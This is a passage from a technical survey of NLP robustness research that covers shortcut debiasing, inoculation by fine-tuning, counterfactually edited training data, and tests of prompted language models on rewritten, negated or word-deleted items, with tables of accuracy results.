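| Combined (product / 0.31) | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

Training raises the main model's score for the correct label with a strength of 1 minus the probability of that label. If the claim is supported, the strength is 1 − 0.19 = 0.81, compared with 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 if the main model were trained alone. The main model already favors the correct label, but its score must rise enough to outweigh the claim-only model. If the claim is refuted, the strength is 0.23 instead of 0.70, because the claim-only model already gives that label a high probability.

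Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, used this method to raise BERT's accuracy on the symmetric test from 56.49% to 66.25%. Its effect on ordinary FEVER accuracy is less clear. Their results table shows a slight rise from 85.99% to 86.46%, but Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, reprint the second figure as 84.46%, which would be a slight fall.

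Training with a product of experts seems more likely to lower FEVER accuracy. In Utama and colleagues' five runs, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 83.3%. Their gain on the symmetric test was also much smaller, from 57.9% to 61.7%, no better than with reweighting. They used a simple claim-only network built on word vectors, and the method may depend heavily on how well that network detects the shortcut.

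Utama and colleagues argue that losing the shortcut is not the only reason ordinary accuracy falls. The main model learns little from any example that the claim-only model gets right, so it has less useful training data. Their own method, *confidence regularization*, keeps these examples but asks for less confident answers. They first train an ordinary "teacher" model, then change its probabilities p̂ to

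p̂_k^(1−β) / Σⱼ p̂ⱼ^(1−β),

where β is the claim-only model's probability for the correct label. The main model then learns to reproduce the changed probabilities. If the teacher gives the three labels 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and β is 0.8, the main model's targets are about 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26. This raised BERT's symmetric accuracy to 60.5% and its FEVER accuracy to 86.4%, so a model can improve on the symmetric pairs without getting worse on ordinary ones.

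All these methods require developers to know the shortcut in advance. Sanh and colleagues avoided this by replacing the claim-only model with TinyBERT, a very small language model that takes the whole input. They expected such a small model to learn mainly shortcuts. After training TinyBERT on MultiNLI, they examined 1,000 of its most confident mistakes. In 43% it had predicted contradiction when the hypothesis contained a negation, and in another 43% it had predicted entailment when the two sentences shared many words.

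Training BERT in a product of experts with TinyBERT raised its accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs, where word overlap gives the wrong answer, from 26.74% to 56.41%. But its accuracy fell from 98.12% to 81.13% on the entailed pairs, and from 84.52% to 81.35% on MultiNLI. Part of the improvement therefore came from predicting entailment less often, including on pairs where entailment was correct.

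Reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut does not necessarily reduce its reliance on another. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a hypothesis-only model to correct BERT's training on MultiNLI, BERT's accuracy on HANS fell from 61.88% to 60.43%. Using a model of the word-overlap shortcut instead raised it to 66.31%, and using both raised it to 68.04%.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also trained BERT on SNLI with a product of experts and tested it on 12 other datasets. It was more accurate than ordinarily trained BERT on ten of them, usually by less than a point and at most by 3.8. It was slightly less accurate on the other two, the matched and mismatched parts of MultiNLI, where they had expected no gain because MultiNLI has much the same shortcuts as SNLI. They tuned the strength of the correction separately on each dataset's development data, so a developer without labeled examples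 from the new source might gain less.

### Using a few challenge examples as a diagnosis

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, trained on challenge examples for a different purpose, to find out why a model fails. The original training data may lack a certain kind of sentence, or the model may be unable to handle it. They took a model that had finished its ordinary training, fine-tuned it on a small number of challenge examples, and tested it again on new examples from both sources. They distinguish three outcomes:

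- The model does well on both tests. The original training data probably lacked variety.
- Neither score changes much. The weakness probably lies in the model.
- The score on the original test falls, whatever happens on the challenge test. The two datasets may have different mixes of labels or different shortcuts.

They applied this to ESIM and another pre-BERT network, using five of Naik and colleagues' stress tests. After fine-tuning on 100 examples containing "and true is true" or "and false is not true", ESIM recovered over 90% of the accuracy it had lost on the tests with those phrases and kept its MultiNLI accuracy. Fine-tuning on misspelled words did not help much, even with a version of ESIM that reads words letter by letter. Fine-tuning didn't help with long premises either, though ESIM had lost only 2.5 points on those.

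The first outcome shows that a model can learn to pass the test, which may be much easier than learning the underlying skill. ESIM may have learned to ignore one phrase without learning anything about negation in general, like the baseline that Naik and colleagues trained on "false is not true".

The number test led to the third outcome. ESIM caught up completely after 100 examples, but its MultiNLI accuracy fell. Liu, Schwartz and Smith doubted that it had learned arithmetic from so few examples, and found that three simple rules could label over 80% of the pairs. They report that 35% of the pairs have "more than" or "less than" in the hypothesis and that 95% of these are neutral. But Naik and colleagues, who built the test, put the phrase in the *premise* of neutral pairs, so Liu and colleagues probably meant the premise. Either way, a model can find most of the neutral pairs without comparing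 any numbers.

The diagnosis does not work when all the challenge examples have the same label, as in the antonym test. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) fine-tuned ESIM on antonym pairs. The model reached nearly perfect accuracy on the antonym test, but its MultiNLI accuracy dropped to just above chance because it had learned to predict "contradiction" every time.

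This kind of loss is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Thorne and Vlachos tried to limit it with *elastic weight consolidation*, which makes it costly to change the parts of the network that matter most for the original task. The new loss is

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where L_new is the loss on the challenge examples, θᵢ* is the value of parameter *i* before the extra fine-tuning and θᵢ its value now. Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the model's original predictions are to that parameter, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty.

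For fact verification, they fine-tuned on the 708 development pairs from the second version of the symmetric data and tested on the remaining 712. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over five runs.

| Training | BERT, FEVER | BERT, symmetric | RoBERTa, FEVER | RoBERTa, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 86.88 | 74.77 | 88.12 | 78.34 |
| FEVER and symmetric pairs mixed | 86.87 | 79.24 | 88.11 | 87.03 |
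| FEVER, then symmetric pairs | 78.82 | 87.07 | 82.51 | 91.01 |
| The same, with elastic weight consolidation | 82.23 | 85.11 | 85.12 | 89.63 |

The penalty recovered about 40% of the performance BERT had lost on FEVER but lowered its score on the symmetric test by 2 points. Thorne and Vlachos attribute the forgetting to the change in labels, since the symmetric pairs are never labeled "insufficient" and the model learns to give that answer less often. This would also explain why mixing the pairs into the FEVER data did not reduce performance on FEVER. Mixing also produced most of the gain for RoBERTa, so it may be the better choice for anyone who still has the original training data.

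A claim-only model gets 50% on complete quadruples, so scores of 85% or more show that these models used both texts. But they may have learned simple rules for matching words between the two, which they could easily pick up from 708 examples written to the same scheme. The gains are also hard to compare because the experiments differ. Untreated BERT scored 74.77% here and 64.4% in Utama and colleagues' test on the second version of the data, and this difference is larger than the improvement from most debiasing methods.

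The third outcome also occurs with newer networks and with pairs not written by programs. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) examines inference from tables instead of sentences. There, fine-tuning a large RoBERTa model on 100 to 300 altered examples improved its accuracy on such examples and lowered it on the original tests.

### Whether training on edited examples helps elsewhere

Human editors produce counterfactually augmented data, so it should be less predictable than the output of a rule. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether it makes better training data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on three sets: 1,700 SNLI pairs, the same pairs plus the edits Kaushik and colleagues had collected (8,300 in all), and 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. They trained 20 models on each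 set, with five different samples of the ordinary pairs, and tested them on MultiNLI.

Adding edited pairs to the training data helped, but adding the same number of ordinary pairs worked just as well. One reason may be that an edited pair repeats most of the original's words. The set with edited pairs had only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the set with only ordinary pairs. Other researchers had found that editing a pair takes about as long as writing a new one. If so, there is little reason to pay for edits.

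MultiNLI is an imperfect test of this because it shares some shortcuts with SNLI. A model that had stopped using them would lose some accuracy on MultiNLI too, which could hide a real improvement. But this can't explain why the models trained on edited data did worse than those trained on either of the other sets on pairs ending in "and false is not true", where relying less on negation should have helped.

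Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*: a model may learn to ignore useful features that editors rarely change. Suppose the premise describes two children eating pizza, and an editor changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something". The verb now separates the two labels, while every other word appears once with each. This is supposed to make shortcuts useless, but it also makes "two" useless, even though the number could also decide the label. If editors mostly change verbs, the model may learn to ignore numbers. Joshi and He prove for a simple linear model that editing too few of the deciding features can be worse than not editing at all.

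They then sorted Kaushik and colleagues' edits by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 examples, half originals and half edits of a single type. The table gives accuracy in percent on different types of edit.

| Training data | Inserted words | Replaced words | Changed negation | Changed quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 74.94 | 75.16 | 69.25 | 74.36 |
| Insertions | 79.30 | 67.83 | 55.00 | 66.31 |
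| Replaced words | 68.61 | 79.70 | 66.00 | 69.90 |
| Replaced phrases | 76.43 | 77.14 | 66.75 | 71.26 |

Models trained on insertions or single-word replacements did better than the ordinary model on the type of edit they were trained on, but worse on the other types shown. Training on phrase replacement, the broadest category, transferred better to other types. The results were more encouraging on BoolQ's yes/no questions, where training on replaced words raised accuracy on changed quantities from 61.00% to 70.75%.

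Mixing more types of edit into a training set of the same size also improved accuracy on MultiNLI. But collecting more edits of the usual kind soon stopped helping. Edited data did better than ordinary SNLI pairs with fewer than about 2,000 examples and worse with more. Better pretraining also seems to reduce the benefit. When trained on edited data rather than ordinary pairs, BERT scored nearly the same on MultiNLI (60.2% versus 59.7%), while RoBERTa scored lower (70.0% versus 73.8%).

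Joshi and He also found a likely cause of the negation problem. The people editing the data had strengthened the shortcut they were supposed to remove. Among hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't", contradictions were even more common in the edited data than in the originals, presumably because adding "not" is an easy way to create one. On MultiNLI pairs with negated hypotheses and a label other than contradiction, training on edited data gave 55.7% accuracy, while training on ordinary pairs gave 63.3%.

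Kaushik and colleagues defended the approach in a 2021 follow-up, which Joshi and He summarize. Kaushik's team found that corrupting the words people had edited lowered models' performance more than corrupting other words, which suggests that editors pick words that matter. Joshi and He accept this but object that editors pick too narrow a range of these words.

Later methods try to widen that range or control where the edits go. *NeuroCounterfactuals* compares training on its looser, machine-written film reviews with training on minimal edits. The looser reviews led to better accuracy on most sentiment datasets from other sources, but human-written edits worked best on tests that were also made of human-written edits. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) has a language model edit only the premise. The hypothesis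 stays the same while the label changes, so the editing can't add a new "not" to the hypothesis.

*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) extends training on machine-written edits to several languages. On SIB200, a topic classification dataset, this training generally made models more accurate on examples that people had edited. Because the test examples were also edited, this result can't show how much the training helps with natural text.

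Even when a model is trained on ordinary data, an improvement on one unfamiliar dataset may not carry over to another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open language models with up to 32 billion parameters on small samples of SNLI or MultiNLI and tested them repeatedly during training on seven other datasets, including HANS. For each dataset, they calculated how far the model's score was above or below the value expected from its score on the training task. These differences were positively correlated for some pairs of datasets and negatively correlated for others. The pattern varied between models, and larger models were no more consistent. One 30-billion-parameter model trained on SNLI reached 86.0% on MultiNLI but only 49.7%, about chance, on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning.

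## Testing language models that are prompted, not fine-tuned

A fine-tuned model learns its task from a labeled training set, so researchers can compare a rewritten test with that set. A prompted model gets only an instruction and perhaps a few solved examples. Researchers can run the same tests on it, but "out-of-distribution" no longer has a clear meaning, because most developers don't disclose their training data. The data may include the benchmark, or even its rewritten version. Many developers also train their models to follow instructions for a wide range of tasks, which may include sentiment analysis or inference.

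Researchers can still compare a model's accuracy before and after an edit, but a drop no longer shows that the model learned a shortcut from SNLI or SemEval. Part of the drop may come from the prompt or the answer format.

### GPT-3.5 on the older tests

*How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* was an early large test of a prompted model. It applied 66 TextFlint rules to 21 datasets and averaged the results of the three prompts that performed best on each dataset. The table shows percent accuracy before and after each edit for text-davinci-003 (a version of GPT-3.5) and fine-tuned BERT.

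| Test | GPT-3.5, no examples | GPT-3.5, three examples | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RevTgt, laptops | 83.62 → 47.04 | 85.98 → 59.14 | 83.69 → 46.14 |
| RevNon, laptops | 82.43 → 39.61 | 85.08 → 55.59 | 85.77 → 43.51 |
| AddDiff, laptops | 83.84 → 77.50 | 85.91 → 88.73 | 83.69 → 70.82 |
| RevTgt, restaurants | 89.38 → 54.60 | 92.52 → 70.68 | 90.44 → 38.72 |
| RevNon, restaurants | 91.58 → 47.93 | 93.01 → 70.95 | 90.55 → 53.09 |
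| AddDiff, restaurants | 89.45 → 55.25 | 92.56 → 89.47 | 90.44 → 55.37 |
| SwapAnt, MultiNLI (matched) | 70.11 → 78.96 | 98.66 → 82.41 | 91.46 → 52.76 |
| SwapAnt, SNLI | 81.39 → 61.44 | 94.65 → 45.41 | 91.59 → 94.84 |

The review scores are not comparable with those on ARTS, because TextFlint has its own versions of the three rules and its own selection of items.

Without examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 did about as badly as BERT on the altered laptop reviews. Adding three examples improved its results on both RevTgt, where the correct answer changes, and RevNon, where it stays the same. If the examples had only made GPT-3.5 more willing to change its answers, it would have improved on RevTgt but done worse on RevNon. The examples therefore seem to have helped it connect opinions with the right aspect.

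The antonym results differ by dataset. On MultiNLI, GPT-3.5 with three examples must have got at least 81% of the items right both before and after the swap (0.9866 + 0.8241 − 1), compared with at least 44% for BERT. On SNLI, BERT did better after the swap, while GPT-3.5 fell below 50%. One possible reason is SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same event. BERT could learn this from half a million training pairs, but a prompted model has to infer it from the instruction and a few examples.

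GPT-3.5 also lost points on whole film reviews because it sometimes answered "neutral" when the prompt asked for "positive" or "negative". It did this more often as the number of examples in the prompt grew, and its accuracy on the unedited reviews fell from about 92% with no examples to about 86% with three. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had trained the model on sentiment tasks with three labels. The edits had little effect. For instance, rewriting opinions as double negations lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point when the prompt contained no examples.

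*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the same tests on six OpenAI models. The newest was gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI had optimized for chat. With three examples in the prompt, it beat text-davinci-003 on the original laptop reviews but scored lower than that model on the RevTgt (53.62%) and RevNon (47.93%) versions. The gaps are about as large as the variation between prompts, so they don't show that the chat model was less robust, but its advantage on the original reviews didn't carry over to the altered ones.

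All these models are far less capable than those of 2026, and researchers have often tested newer models on newly written edits rather than the older sets. They have also used the older sets for purposes other than testing. *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (2024) used the symmetric FEVER pairs when setting up a prompted system, then measured its accuracy on other datasets.

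### How much the prompt and the answer format matter

GPT-3.5 averaged 55.25% on AddDiff for restaurants, with a standard deviation of 20 points across the three prompts. That spread is larger than many of the differences between models on these tests. These were the best prompts the researchers had found, so an ordinary user's prompt might do worse.

A prompt can also change how often a model uses a particular label without much effect on its overall accuracy. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compares prompts on the SemEval-2014 reviews. Adding a few examples to the prompt raised the share of neutral items that a GPT model labeled correctly from 46% to 63%, but its overall accuracy rose only from 84% to 85%. RevTgt and RevNon mostly turn praise into criticism or the reverse, so a prompt that makes the model answer "neutral" more often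 could lower its scores on the rewritten reviews while barely changing its score on the originals.

When the answer is longer than one word, its format also affects the score. *Single Ground Truth Is Not Enough* (2024) covers a task in which the model lists each aspect in a review with its category, the opinion words and the sentiment. On one set of restaurant reviews, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of 32.18% when the prompt asked for the sentiment first and 38.45% when it asked for the opinion words first. Most of this gap came from the scoring, which accepted only one exact wording. When the scoring accepted several wordings, the scores were 49.01% and 49.89%, respectively.

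Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of wording but have others. Kodavali and Singh (2026) cite evidence in *LANTERN* that models favor certain positions or option letters. They edit the options instead of the question, for example by replacing the correct answer with "None of these", which then becomes the correct answer. In one example, a model answers an astronomy question correctly but switches to "All of the above" when that option appears. A model may therefore fail a rewritten item even though it understood the text.

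### Edits written by GPT-4o and checked by people

*FLUKE* tests three fine-tuned models (BERT, GPT-2 and T5) and five prompted ones, including newer models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, which reason before they answer. It covers six tasks, with about 100 edited items for each type of edit. GPT-4o generated the edits, and those for classification tasks passed two rounds of human checks.

The score, U, measures how often an edit changes whether the model is right. Let oᵢ be 1 if the model gets original item *i* right and 0 if it doesn't, and let mᵢ be the same for the edited version, judged by that version's own label. For N items,

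U = (100 / N) · Σᵢ |mᵢ − oᵢ|.

An item adds to U if the model gets exactly one of its two versions right. Improvements therefore count as instability, on the reasoning that a model that is right only after an edit depends on how the text happens to be written. Accuracy can hide this instability. If 10 of 100 items go from right to wrong and 10 others go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, but U is 20%.

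A disadvantage of U is that a high value does not always mean the edit hurt performance. In named entity recognition, where the model finds the names of people, places and organizations, GPT-5's highest U (22.0%) came from replacing names and cultural references with ones from regions that are probably rare in training data. The new names were generally easier for the models to identify.

U also includes chance variation. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 ran at a temperature of 1, which makes answers partly random, while the other prompted models ran at 0. The two reasoning models might therefore have had a U above zero even if nobody had edited the text, so comparing edits for the same model is safer than comparing models.

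By that comparison, negation was the most disruptive edit for both reasoning models on every task except named entity recognition. The table gives U in percent.

| Task | GPT-5, negation | GPT-5, all edits | DeepSeek R1, negation | DeepSeek R1, all edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 16.7 | 3.6 | 17.7 | 4.4 |
| Coreference (what a pronoun refers to) | 22.4 | 7.7 | 30.6 | 10.5 |
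| Contradictions in dialogues | 25.0 | 8.4 | 25.0 | 8.2 |
| Named entity recognition | 10.5 | 9.3 | 15.2 | 13.0 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 7.0 | 1.6 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Following instructions | 23.0 | 8.8 | 23.0 | 12.3 |

These figures are imprecise because they come from about 100 items. GPT-5's 22.4% on coreference has a 95% confidence interval from 15.3% to 31.7%, which overlaps with DeepSeek R1's.

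The sentiment figures look worse than they are. Negation reversed the correct label of only about 53% of the reviews, so a model that ignored every negation would have a U of about 53%. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 were far below that, so they must have responded correctly to most of the reversals. Some of their remaining errors may come from doubtful labels, because the people who labeled the negated reviews agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement). Fine-tuned BERT had a U of 22.9%, so the newer models improved on it by only five or six points.

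Models have made more progress on mathematics. In one original problem, a third of the 12 girls and a quarter of the 12 boys in a class are on a school team, and the model must work out how many students are not. The answer is 17. In the edited version, these students are the ones *not* on the team, so the answer becomes 7. GPT-5 had a U of 7.0% on such edits, compared with 15% to 18% for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Larger size alone helped much less here. Going from 8 to 405 billion parameters lowered Llama 3.1's U from 10% to 2% for spelling errors, but only from 22% to 18% for negation.

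Warning GPT-5 about the kind of edit the researchers had made brought no consistent gain across the six tasks either. Its U for negation rose by 4 points in mathematics but fell by 5 in following instructions.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy differed dramatically depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix or as the word "not". A test set that negates sentences only by inserting "not" could therefore misrepresent how a model handles negation in general.

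### When a model may know the original answer

*FLUKE* attributes the failures on negated mathematics problems to memorization. That is plausible because the original problems are public, but U only records that the model was right on one version and wrong on the other. The model may have recalled the old answer or misread the new question.

A model that has memorized the answer to an original item will look more robust on edits that preserve the label, because the old answer is still right, and less robust on edits that change it. If the training data also includes the edited items, the model's scores could be too high on both kinds of edit.

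To separate memory from misreading, researchers can check whether a model's wrong answer to an altered problem is the correct answer to the original. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) did this with 50 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. They swapped a word to change the task, such as "maximum" for "minimum", and ran each model's program on the tests for the original problem. In 46% of cases across six models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the program passed those tests, meaning it had solved the original problem instead of the altered one.

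The name of the requested function was an important clue. Replacing it with a neutral word lowered the share of old solutions to 34%. With the name intact, programs still passed about 85% of the time after the researchers deleted 90% of the problem's words, which suggests that the models recognized familiar problems from very little text. But the 54% of programs that failed the old tests did not necessarily solve the edited problem, since a broken program would fail those tests too. The models were also writing programs, so they may have treated the function name as more authoritative than one odd word in the description.

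A model can repeat an old answer without having seen the test item. For example, a model that answers Madrid when asked for a city that is *not* the capital of Spain has learned the fact from many other texts. Yoon and colleagues found that when models did change their answer to such questions, they chose something from the same category, such as another city, in 87% to 98% of cases, so they generally identified the kind of answer the question required.

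### Deleting the words a reader would need

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) ran the most direct test of memorization for natural language inference. They deleted all the nouns or verbs, or shuffled the words, and kept the original label as the correct answer. Human readers find many of the resulting items hard or impossible to label. High scores are therefore suspect, unlike in most tests, because a model that still scores well must be using something other than the deleted words. It could have memorized the item or be relying on cues that the deletion left in place, such as "not" in the hypothesis.

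They compared MultiNLI with Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models, which leaves fewer such cues. Because models start from lower accuracy on ANLI, the comparison uses the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

R = 100 · (s_edited − c) / (s_original − c),

where *s* is accuracy and *c* is the accuracy expected from guessing. Deleting the nouns lowered fine-tuned RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI from 87.8% to 72.8%. With three labels, *c* is 33.3%, so R is 39.5 / 54.5, or 72%.

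Garbled text also made many models give the same answer nearly every time. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one answer to 87% of the MultiNLI items, up from 52%. Its accuracy fell partly because of this habit, even where its scores for the three answers still contained useful information. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore used *centered accuracy*. If s_ik is the model's score for answer *k* on item *i*, the prediction is the answer with the highest value of

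s_ik − s̄_k,

where s̄_k is the average score for that answer over all items with the same edit. Suppose the averages are −0.5 for neutral and −2.0 for contradiction, and one item has scores of −0.6 and −1.2. The model would normally answer "neutral", but contradiction is 0.8 above its average and neutral is 0.1 below, so the corrected answer is "contradiction". For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this raised R on MultiNLI from 22% to 49%.

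The correction needs no labeled examples, but it makes sense only if the correct answers are reasonably balanced across the labels. On the antonym test, where every correct answer is "contradiction", it would penalize a model for correctly preferring that answer.

The next table gives R without nouns, in percent, for the two benchmarks and the researchers' new items. The prompts contained no examples, and only Grok 4.7 reasoned before answering. RoBERTa's results use ordinary accuracy. Those of Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 do too, because the scores needed for the correction were not available for these two models.

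| Model | MultiNLI | ANLI | New items, MultiNLI style | New items, without the usual cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72 | 24 | Not reported | Not reported |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 |
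| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |

Every model that answered directly retained far more on MultiNLI (36% to 72%) than on ANLI (14% to 29%). Fine-tuned RoBERTa showed the same gap. The two sizes of OLMo 3 were nearly equal on MultiNLI. Grok 4.7 retained almost as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI. It was the only reasoning model, and it answered only the first 400 items of each task, so it isn't clear whether reasoning made the difference.

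Putting five examples without nouns in the prompt did not help models handle missing nouns any better than five ordinary examples did. Fine-tuned models do adapt; training RoBERTa on text without nouns raised its accuracy on such text from 72.8% to 77.7%.

### Why dataset cues explain the results better than memorization

Memorization does not seem to explain the gap, because models do not appear to have seen more of MultiNLI than of ANLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public pretraining data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for 13-word sequences from the benchmarks. They found matches for 21% of MultiNLI's premises, but for over 70% of those in the first two of ANLI's three rounds, which use text from Wikipedia. Few long hypotheses from either dataset had matches (1% to 4%), so the data seem to contain more of the source texts than of the test items.

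Models also did no better on premises that appeared in the pretraining data. Of 80 comparisons between these premises and the others, seven showed a reliable difference, and these went in both directions. Chance alone would produce about four. In another check, Qwen3.8-27B had to guess a missing word that appeared nowhere else in the item. It succeeded about as often on ANLI as on MultiNLI.

These checks could miss some exposure. The search covered OLMo 2's data instead of OLMo 3's, and it would not find paraphrased copies. The training data for most of the other models are secret.

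Results on "easy" and "hard" MultiNLI items support the other explanation. The researchers separated the items with a hypothesis-only classifier, as Gururangan and colleagues did with SNLI. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the easy items than on the hard ones when nouns were removed, and 18.1 points less when the premise was removed. But when the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removed "not", "no" and "never", it lost more on the easy items. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.8-27B showed the same reversal, which one would expect if the models had been relying on those words.

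The pattern did not hold for every model. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy items when the nouns were missing, and Mistral Large 3 showed no difference. These models may still have memorized MultiNLI, or they may use cues that the simple classifier can't detect, such as word overlap.

The strongest evidence comes from 368 items that none of the tested models could have seen. The premises are sentences written for Wikipedia after September 1, 2026. Two language models that were not tested wrote the hypotheses for 316 of the items, following MultiNLI's instructions for 168 and avoiding the best-known cues for 148. The other 52 items pair old and new versions of sentences from Wikipedia articles. Fourteen volunteers labeled the pairs without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only items on which the labels matched.

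With nouns removed, all eight prompted models retained more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items than on the items without the usual cues. With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested retained less on the MultiNLI-style items (42% to 59%) than on the cue-free items (62% to 74%). Memorization can't explain either result. The models could do the task without the cues, since they answered 93% to 98% of the unedited cue-free items correctly.

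However, the new items imitate MultiNLI imperfectly. A classifier trained on MultiNLI's hypotheses and tested without the premises scored 65.5% on the MultiNLI-style items and 54.3% on MultiNLI itself, so the cues in the MultiNLI-style items seem stronger. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer. Most items have a label from only one volunteer, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The researchers used only one prompt for each task.

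The cues also don't seem to explain the whole gap between the benchmarks. OLMo 3 32B retained 57% on the new cue-free items but only 19% on ANLI. ANLI's writers tried to make the items difficult, so its answers may depend more on the exact nouns.

A model can also answer correctly without the deleted words because it already knows the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with evidence passages. A simple classifier that saw only the yes/no questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the wording revealed little about the answers. Yet without the evidence, five language models retained 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, measured by how well their scores separated "yes" from "no" questions. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorized the questions, and biomedical knowledge is the more likely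 explanation.

They recommend that anyone who reports robustness on an inference benchmark also report how well a model can score when given only the hypothesis and, where possible, add items written after the models' training data was collected.

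## Whether the scores predict performance on natural text

Someone choosing a model usually wants to know how it will handle text that people write for their own purposes, not reviews with "heedless" service or sentences that end in "and true is true". A person who cites a low score on a rewritten test as a warning may be making any of three claims:

- The model has a weakness that also affects it on natural text.
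- The size of the drop forecasts how much accuracy the model will lose in use.
- The models that do best on the rewritten test will also do best in use.

There is fairly good evidence that rewritten tests find real weaknesses in models. However, the scores are a poor guide to how much those weaknesses lower performance on natural text, and the evidence is mixed on whether models rank in the same order on both.

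### Mixed reviews that nobody rewrote

Some customer reviews express different sentiments about different aspects even before the ARTS rules alter them. BERT-PT was much less accurate on the few SemEval test items in which the target's sentiment differs from that of every other aspect. The table adds 95% confidence intervals for these items and the accuracy on all the others, both calculated from the figures that Xing and colleagues report. Scores are percent accuracy.

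| Reviews | All items | Mixed items | 95% interval for mixed items | All other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops | 78.53 | 59.32 (35 of 59) | 47 to 71 | 80.5 |
| Restaurants | 86.70 | 63.93 (78 of 122) | 55 to 72 | 89.5 |

Even the upper ends of the intervals are well below the accuracy on the other items, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the disagreement between aspects may not be the only cause. A target also counts as different if the writer mentions it neutrally while praising something else, and models often get neutral items wrong anyway.

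BERT-PT scored 18 to 24 points higher on the rewritten reviews than on the naturally mixed ones, so the rewritten reviews did not exaggerate the problem. After RevNon made the sentiment toward the other aspects the opposite of the sentiment toward the target, BERT-PT still scored 83.70% on laptops and 81.76% on restaurants. RevNon can only edit reviews with explicit opinion words, whereas customers with mixed feelings often express them less plainly. BERT-PT classified over 92% of the editable reviews correctly before the edit.

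The cause seems to be largely the training data. When Xing and colleagues trained BERT-PT on MAMS, the dataset in which every sentence expresses different sentiments about different aspects, the model scored 85.10% on the MAMS test reviews.

### Why a large drop can cost little

If a model gets 90% of ordinary sentences right but only 40% of sentences with a double negation, and 2% of the sentences it handles contain one, its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 90 + 0.02 × 40 = 89%. A test of only double negations would show a drop of 50 points, but the weakness lowers overall accuracy by one point.

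A milder weakness can cost more. If the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 75% on long sentences, and these make up 30% of the text, it loses 4.5 points overall. In general,

cost = q(a − b),

where *a* is the accuracy on ordinary items, *b* the accuracy on the difficult ones and *q* the share of difficult items in the text. A rewritten test can measure *a* and *b* but not *q*, because its authors decide how many difficult items it contains.

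In the SemEval data, *q* for the naturally mixed reviews is 9.2% for laptops and 10.9% for restaurants. BERT-PT's weakness on these reviews therefore lowers its overall accuracy by about 2.0 points on laptops and 2.8 on restaurants. The falls in Xing and colleagues' headline comparison, which uses the group score, are roughly ten times as large, at 25 and 27 points.

Naik and colleagues made a similar estimate for antonyms in MultiNLI, attributing only 5% of a leading model's mistakes to them. For a model that gets a quarter of the pairs wrong, those mistakes would lower accuracy by little more than one point, but the best system's accuracy was 59 points lower on the antonym test than on MultiNLI.

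These estimates hold only for text with the same mix of items. On a website where most reviewers weigh good points against bad ones, *q* could be close to 1, and BERT-PT would lose most of the 21 to 26 points. Average accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. A program that reads medical notes may rarely miss the "no" in "no sign of infection", but that mistake could matter more than many others.

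### Losses on challenge sets and on other datasets

Gupta and colleagues collected evidence on both kinds of loss. They searched 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 for experiments that train a model on one dataset and test it on another, and kept 101 such combinations. They then fine-tuned 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on the training datasets.

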